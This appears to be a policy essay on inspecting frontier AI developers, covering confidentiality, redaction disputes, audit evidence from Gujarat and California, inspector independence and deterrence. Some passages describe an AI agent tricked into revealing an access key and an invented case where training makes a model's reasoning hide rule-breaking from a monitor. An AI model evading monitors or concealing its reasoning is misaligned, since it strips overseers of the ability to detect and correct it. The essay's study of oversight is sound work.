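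Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. The duty to delete reduces the damage from a future leak, but it should be read cautiously. If the AI Office discarded Larkspur's logs after a reassuring first look, it could not re-examine them if a similar incident happened two years later.

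### The companies' case for secrecy

An inspector who learns that a certain mixture of training data works well cannot unlearn it. If she joins a rival, she could steer its research in the right direction without taking any files, and perhaps without meaning to. The courts offer limited help afterwards. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI employees because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used it (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, but a company that really had lost a secret this way would have to meet the same standard, so it makes sense for developers to concentrate on prevention.

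Each organisation with access to a model is another place from which someone could steal it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had been targeted twice that year. In March, attackers found a researcher's badly secured web application, got an AI agent to reveal an access key and spent about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner because heavy usage was normal for it. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the flaw, and METR believes the attackers did not.

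METR thinks nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and neither involved model weights. But METR, an assessor with a security certification and outside consultants, still had two incidents that it considered near misses. A new inspectorate that held copies of several developers' weights would be a much more attractive target than METR was.

Published safety details can also help attackers. Anthropic said publicly in October that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, Infobae reports. For example, people can use a precise account of what a monitoring system misses to avoid it. Musser adds that even high-level information about how a developer collects data could help someone plant manipulated examples online for the next model to learn from.

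The risks that someone will steal trade secrets from a regulator, or that inspectors will disclose them after leaving, are reasons to limit even the regulator's access. The risk of helping attackers is mainly a reason to limit what the regulator publishes.

### What Anthropic redacted

Critics mainly object that the facts a company calls secret are often the ones that reveal a risk. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes large developers as gatekeepers of information about how their systems are built and operate. The dispute over publication rights in October 2026 was partly about this overlap, and METR's report on Anthropic provided a clear example of it a month later.

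METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it looked at test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

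METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the agreement Anthropic announced that October limits redactions to narrow categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

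The remaining evidence is noticeably weaker. In METR's main analysis, an index of benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. But Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026) points out that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe that the speed-up was small. METR had further reasons to believe it was large but cannot show them to that reader.

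Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. This is a better reason than most, because the danger under study was rapid progress. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, not from a government bound to secrecy. No American authority has a routine right to the full report. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

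Anthropic's risk report from August is harder to defend. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

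Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false, but it left out an important uncertainty. Including the words "possibly more than 2" would have revealed almost nothing about Anthropic's methods to a rival.

A review of other redactions was more favorable. METR (2025) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance.

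### What each safeguard costs

Inspectors can read sensitive files on the developer's premises and leave them there, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in summer 2026. A thief who steals an inspector's laptop then gets very little. But the inspector can use only the tools the developer allows, and she can't show a puzzling file to a specialist elsewhere. She may also return to find that the file has changed. She can detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. She takes the hash away and leaves the file with the developer. If anyone alters even one character, computing the hash again will give a different result. An outsider can learn practically nothing about a long log from its hash. The hash can't be used to recover a deleted log, so the inspector also needs an order to preserve records.

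Developers may also want to restrict or read the inspector's notes, because one page could describe an entire training method. Banning notes would make a large investigation impossible, since nobody can remember the contents of 1,300 transcripts. Reading her notes is less damaging, but it shows the company what she suspects. If many of them are about the April logs, Larkspur's managers will know which questions to prepare for. A reasonable compromise is to have a security officer from outside the team under investigation check the notes for listed items, such as the numerical settings of a training run, without telling the managers what else the notes contain.

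Assessors can restrict what they share with one another. In a February post, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and random code names, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model reveals information. These barriers limit the damage from any one leak, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake. METR's policy also discourages staff from making sweeping comparisons between developers outside official communications, such as saying that no laboratory is close to a certain ability, though politicians might find those comparisons more useful than anything else METR knows.

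A cooling-off period would bar an inspector from working for a rival for, say, a year after she leaves. AI changes so quickly that much of what she knows would be out of date by then. She would probably expect to be paid for the wait, and some good candidates would refuse the job. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining another company, so a reliable cooling-off period for private assessors there might need legislation.

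A confidential annex lets the inspector give the regulator all her evidence while the public gets a shorter report. This avoids most of the takings problem, and the freedom-of-information exemption would usually protect the annex. But the two versions can come to differ without public readers noticing, as happened with Anthropic's estimate in August. METR noticed because it had read both. So somebody independent should compare them and confirm that the public version isn't misleading.

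Explaining why material was redacted helps readers judge how much is missing. For its study of four developers in early 2026, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A statement like this is short and very informative. Sometimes, though, describing a redaction would reveal the secret, which made some of Anthropic's redactions hard for METR to explain.

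A company can also avoid redactions by leaving a fact out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February report in which Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence but made no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence.

The strongest safeguard against excessive redaction is a neutral official who can read the original and overrule the company. Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a chance to suggest another way to inform the public. Federal law on hazardous chemicals has a similar process and lets members of the public ask for a review, but under the FRONTIER Act only the federal and participating state attorneys general could ask for one.

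Review takes time, requires officials who understand AI, and adds another office that could leak. The company needs a chance to appeal before publication, because publication cannot be reversed, but a long appeal could make a warning useless. If the reviewing official can consider only whether the information is a genuine trade secret, she will have to approve redactions that hide a serious risk. Hattingh would therefore forbid developers to redact a trade secret when the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it.

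### One finding for three readers

In an invented example, Larkspur rewards a model for writing shorter reasoning before it answers, which cuts the model's running cost by 40 per cent. But the model also learns to leave out the remarks that used to reveal when it was breaking a rule. An inspector discovers this and writes three versions of her finding.

The regulator gets the most detail:

> From 2 April, Larkspur reduced the model's reward for each extra hundred words of reasoning. The annex gives the formula, the settings and the location of 12 saved copies of the model. The monitor caught 90 of 100 planted violations before the change and 60 of 100 after it. Two engineers reported the fall on 9 April. Staff have used the model internally since 20 April.

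Officials need the formula to test whether the shorter reasoning really caused the fall, and whether Larkspur's repair works.

The board gets a decision to make:

A cost-saving change in training has weakened the monitoring of Larkspur's newest model. The monitoring now misses 40 of 100 test violations, up from 10. Managers put the model into use 11 days after two engineers reported the problem. Reversing the change would raise the model's running cost by about two-thirds. The board should decide whether to suspend internal use until the monitoring recovers.

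Directors are entitled to know the company's secrets, but they don't need the formula to make this decision, and some may sit on other companies' boards.

The public version is shorter:

> A change in how Larkspur trained a model made the model's written reasoning a less reliable sign of rule-breaking. In tests, monitoring caught 60 of 100 planted violations, down from 90 before the change. Larkspur began using the model internally after staff reported the problem. This report omits the details of the training method, which are important evidence for the report's conclusion about the cause. A government reviewer has read them and agrees that they can remain secret.

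Larkspur might object that attackers could learn from the figure of 60 how often they would go undetected. That could justify a short delay in publication while engineers repair the monitoring, since the regulator already has the figure.

The company would fight harder to remove the words "a change in how Larkspur trained a model". A rival could guess from them that something Larkspur tried had gone wrong, and knowledge of what does not work can be a trade secret. But without those words, readers would assume that the monitor was faulty, and other developers using similar methods would not know to check their own models. Larkspur could probably delete the phrase under a law that lets developers redact any genuine trade secret, but it would probably have to keep it under Hattingh's test.

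## What makes inspectors independent, competent and effective?

Auditors report more honestly when the company they check neither chooses nor pays them, and when somebody rechecks their work. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Whether inspections then reduce harm depends on which sites inspectors visit and what happens to violators. Field experiments on pollution and workplace safety have produced different results.

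### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row. But many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile factory cost about 40,000.

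Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test different terms for auditors. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system and kept the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

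Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of the experiment that auditors put 7 per cent of factories over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent were. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

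About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because factories slightly over the limit faced little risk of a serious penalty if auditors reported them honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

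The average is sensitive to a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also could not tell which part of the package mattered most, because they introduced the parts together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped.

### Why some inspections work better than others

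California's workplace safety agency randomly selected businesses in hazardous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent relative to the comparison group, though the true reductions could be as small as 2 and 8 per cent. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales.

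Researchers counted workers' compensation claims because employers' injury logs can be misleading. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. Reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency fined a few of them heavily for poor records. An AI authority should expect the same problem, because the developers it watches most closely may report the most incidents.

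The California study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not know which businesses had been in the original lottery, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. For that reason, a review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate".

A larger study avoided this weakness by using a federal lottery among workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported it, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. This figure is larger because it covers a longer period and measures the effect of an actual inspection,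 whereas the 3 per cent figure includes the roughly one-fifth of chosen workplaces that were never inspected. The 3 per cent figure is safer to rely on because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

Even a small effect can justify a cheap inspection. According to Conversable Economist (2024), the federal visits cost about $3,400 each, and the later paper estimated the social benefit at roughly $125,000.

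Alongside the audit experiment, Gujarat doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). When the pollution board's staff chose where to go, they visited half the factories less than once a year but might visit the dirtiest ones ten times. The random visits therefore found fewer of the extreme violators, which the board punished most severely. The paper's model suggests that visits chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

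These results are compatible. California chose workplaces at random only from hazardous industries, so its inspections were already targeted. Better targeting might have helped the federal programme too. Conversable Economist reports that visiting the workplaces with the worst injury records over four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme did. Machine learning would have raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times, so a simple rule that officials can explain would capture most of the benefit. Some visits should still be random, because otherwise a company with a clean record would know it won't be inspected.

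### What carries over to AI

There are so few frontier developers that an authority could inspect them all, so the Gujarat lesson about targeting applies to what inspectors examine within each company. At Larkspur, an inspector could spend most of her time on break-in tests of unreleased models and the rest on other records chosen at random, in case she is wrong about where the danger lies.

Having few developers also makes it hard to learn whether inspections work, because comparing three inspected companies with two uninspected ones would reveal little. An authority could instead randomise within companies, for example by rechecking a random half of Larkspur's 200 test projects and later comparing lapses in the two halves. This comparison would probably understate the benefit, because engineers on different projects talk to one another.

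Serious incidents are too rare to be used to measure success. If all the frontier developers together caused five every two years, a reduction as large as California's would prevent about one every four years, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The authority would have to count smaller failures, such as test machines left online or planted violations that a monitor misses. Developers might then concentrate on whatever it counts.

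The Gujarat colleges could repeat a reading ten days later because a factory would usually still be producing similar pollution. Larkspur could take its machine offline and retrain the model in that time, so a recheck at an AI laboratory has to use preserved logs and saved copies of models.

According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about who can block a release last longest. An inspector could review a company's decision-making once a year but would need to test its models far more often. The paper cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, and at that rate a yearly test would miss about two models in three.

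The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to check against. An AI inspector can establish whether a machine was online, but no instrument measures whether a catastrophic risk is "acceptable". Random rechecks would work best on facts like a machine's online status, and two honest assessors could still disagree about the overall risk.

### Payment, choice and access

A company can get a friendly report without bribery by hiring an auditor known to be lenient, and other auditors will notice who gets the work. Duflo and colleagues' 2013 paper cites research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

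Public regulators can have the same problem if companies can choose among them. In 2007 Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, changed its legal status, which moved it to a federal regulator that collected fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that regulator.

Staff moves between the oversight body and the companies it inspects are a harder problem. An inspector who hopes to work at Larkspur may go easy on it, and a former Larkspur engineer may defend methods she helped to design. But former employees also know where to look for violations, and a long ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

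An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

Remedies for these conflicts work best together. If Larkspur paid into a common fund but still chose its assessor, assessors would still compete to be lenient. If an authority assigned the assessor but Larkspur negotiated the fee, Larkspur could underfund the work. Rechecks alone would catch some false reports, but assessors who wanted to be hired again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument about Gujarat, where the old system already had term limits and the threat of decertification. The FRONTIER Act may have the same weakness, because it relies heavily on the threat that a verifier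 will lose its licence.

For AI, the authority could charge each frontier developer a levy based on its revenue, pay assessors from the proceeds, and have a separate team repeat a fifth of their checks. The levy should not depend on how many faults the assessors find, and developers should not be able to reduce it after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose a body similar to this second team, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

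Random assignment is harder with so few qualified assessors. If four organisations can do the work but one already advises Larkspur and another has no staff free, only two are left to choose from. Assessors also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where clients are complex, as in financial auditing. A three-year term that the company can neither end early nor renew would give an assessor time to learn without letting her earn another contract through leniency. With two assessors on staggered terms, one would always know the company well.

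One advantage of having few assessors is that a well-known firm has more reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced honest reporting without regulation.

### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and the largest banks work for regulators, so the companies they inspect cannot send them away. They get to know the staff and equipment, and can start asking questions within hours of an accident.

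Resident inspectors can also become too sympathetic to the people they watch, which regulators call capture. They rely on the company's staff for explanations every day, and a good working relationship makes the job easier. The evidence is mainly individual cases and internal reviews, so it shows how capture can happen but not how often.

Bank examiners' independence can depend as much on their own managers as on the banks they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. Beim reported in 2009 that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues and supervisors before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her managers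 had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Resident inspectors may also fail to recognise what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator had resident inspectors at the plant throughout the years the corrosion was developing.

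The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotation weakens friendships between inspectors and plant staff, but each new inspector has to learn the plant. In AI, where systems change faster, it would make sense to combine resident inspectors with visiting ones who report to a different manager. Residents could tell the visitors where to look, and visitors could question anything the residents had come to regard as normal. Residents' reports should also preserve disagreements, so that a superior cannot quietly soften a finding.

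### Finding people who can do the work

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Some people will accept lower pay for a few years because they care about the work, but an inspectorate that relied on such people would lose staff just as they became useful. Bank regulators have had a partial solution for decades. Congress lets several of them pay above the ordinary scale, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers its costs with fees from those banks.

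Not every inspector needs to know how to train a frontier model. Gomez and colleagues say that checking a model's behaviour requires scarce AI safety specialists, whereas ordinary security and IT auditors can learn to check access controls, logs and incident responses. Checking who has the authority to stop a release requires even less technical knowledge. An experienced network auditor could have found Larkspur's connected test machine. An inspectorate might therefore employ a small group of AI researchers alongside a larger group of security auditors, investigators and accountants, and hire outside specialists for unusual cases.

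Larkspur's internal auditors could do some of the routine work. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. Because they already have access to the company's secrets, using them exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they may be less independent. A public inspector could repeat a random sample of their checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and take over the work if the results differed.

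An inspector also needs computing power to rerun tests on large models. METR relied on free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents. A company could slow an unwelcome inquiry by providing fewer credits, so the levy should pay for computing or the law should require developers to supply it. For sensitive models, the inspector might have to use the developer's machines, with guaranteed time on them and control over her own tests.

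Inspectors who rely on AI to read the evidence can check samples of its work, but a sample with no violations may still leave many undetected. Suppose an AI reader clears a million transcripts, and inspectors reread 300 of them at random and find no violations. They can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the cleared transcripts contain a violation, but that could still be almost 10,000 transcripts.

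Inspectors can test the reader by secretly adding fake violations to the files and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 of 100, they know roughly how well it detects violations of that kind, but not how well it detects kinds they didn't think of.

Choosing which model should do the reading is also difficult. Using another developer's model would avoid having a model assess its own conduct, but could require sending Larkspur's secrets to a rival. The inspectorate could instead run an independent model on Larkspur's premises, but would have to test whether it was good enough.

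### When a larger fine cannot replace inspection

A company that weighs only money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. Breaking the rule is unprofitable only when *p* × *s* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors discover the violation, *s* is the chance that the authority then fines the company, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Larkspur could save $2 million a year by deliberately leaving its test machines connected to the internet. Each unannounced visit has a 10 per cent chance of discovering this, and the authority imposes a fine for half the violations it discovers. If the visits are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* visits discovers the violation is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

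| Visits a year | Chance of discovery | Chance of a fine | Fine at which Larkspur breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | $40 million |
| 4 | 34% | 17% | $11.6 million |
| 12 | 72% | 36% | $5.6 million |

By this calculation, one visit a year with a fine of just over $40 million would deter Larkspur as effectively as monthly visits with a fine of just over $5.6 million. The larger fine seems cheaper for the government, since raising a fine costs less than hiring inspectors. The economist Gary Becker made this argument in general form in 1968.

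But a law may cap the fine. If the cap were $10 million, the authority would need at least five visits a year to make the violation unprofitable. If it were $1 million, as it is for a single violation in California, Larkspur would come out $1 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught and fined. More inspections would not help unless prosecutors could charge several violations or a court could order the company to stop.

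Officials may also hesitate to impose a very large fine, and a company will fight it harder. If the authority imposed the $40 million fine in only a tenth of the cases it discovered, Larkspur's expected loss with one visit a year would fall from $2 million to $400,000. A company also cannot pay more than it has, which matters when a small developer could cause damage far beyond its own value.

A fine can't deter a lapse that nobody knows about. Larkspur's staff, for example, didn't know that a machine was online in May. Fines might encourage the company to monitor its machines better, but someone still has to find the faults that its monitoring misses. If a machine would otherwise stay online indefinitely and every inspection were certain to detect it, the machine would stay connected for six months on average with yearly inspections, and for about two weeks with monthly ones.
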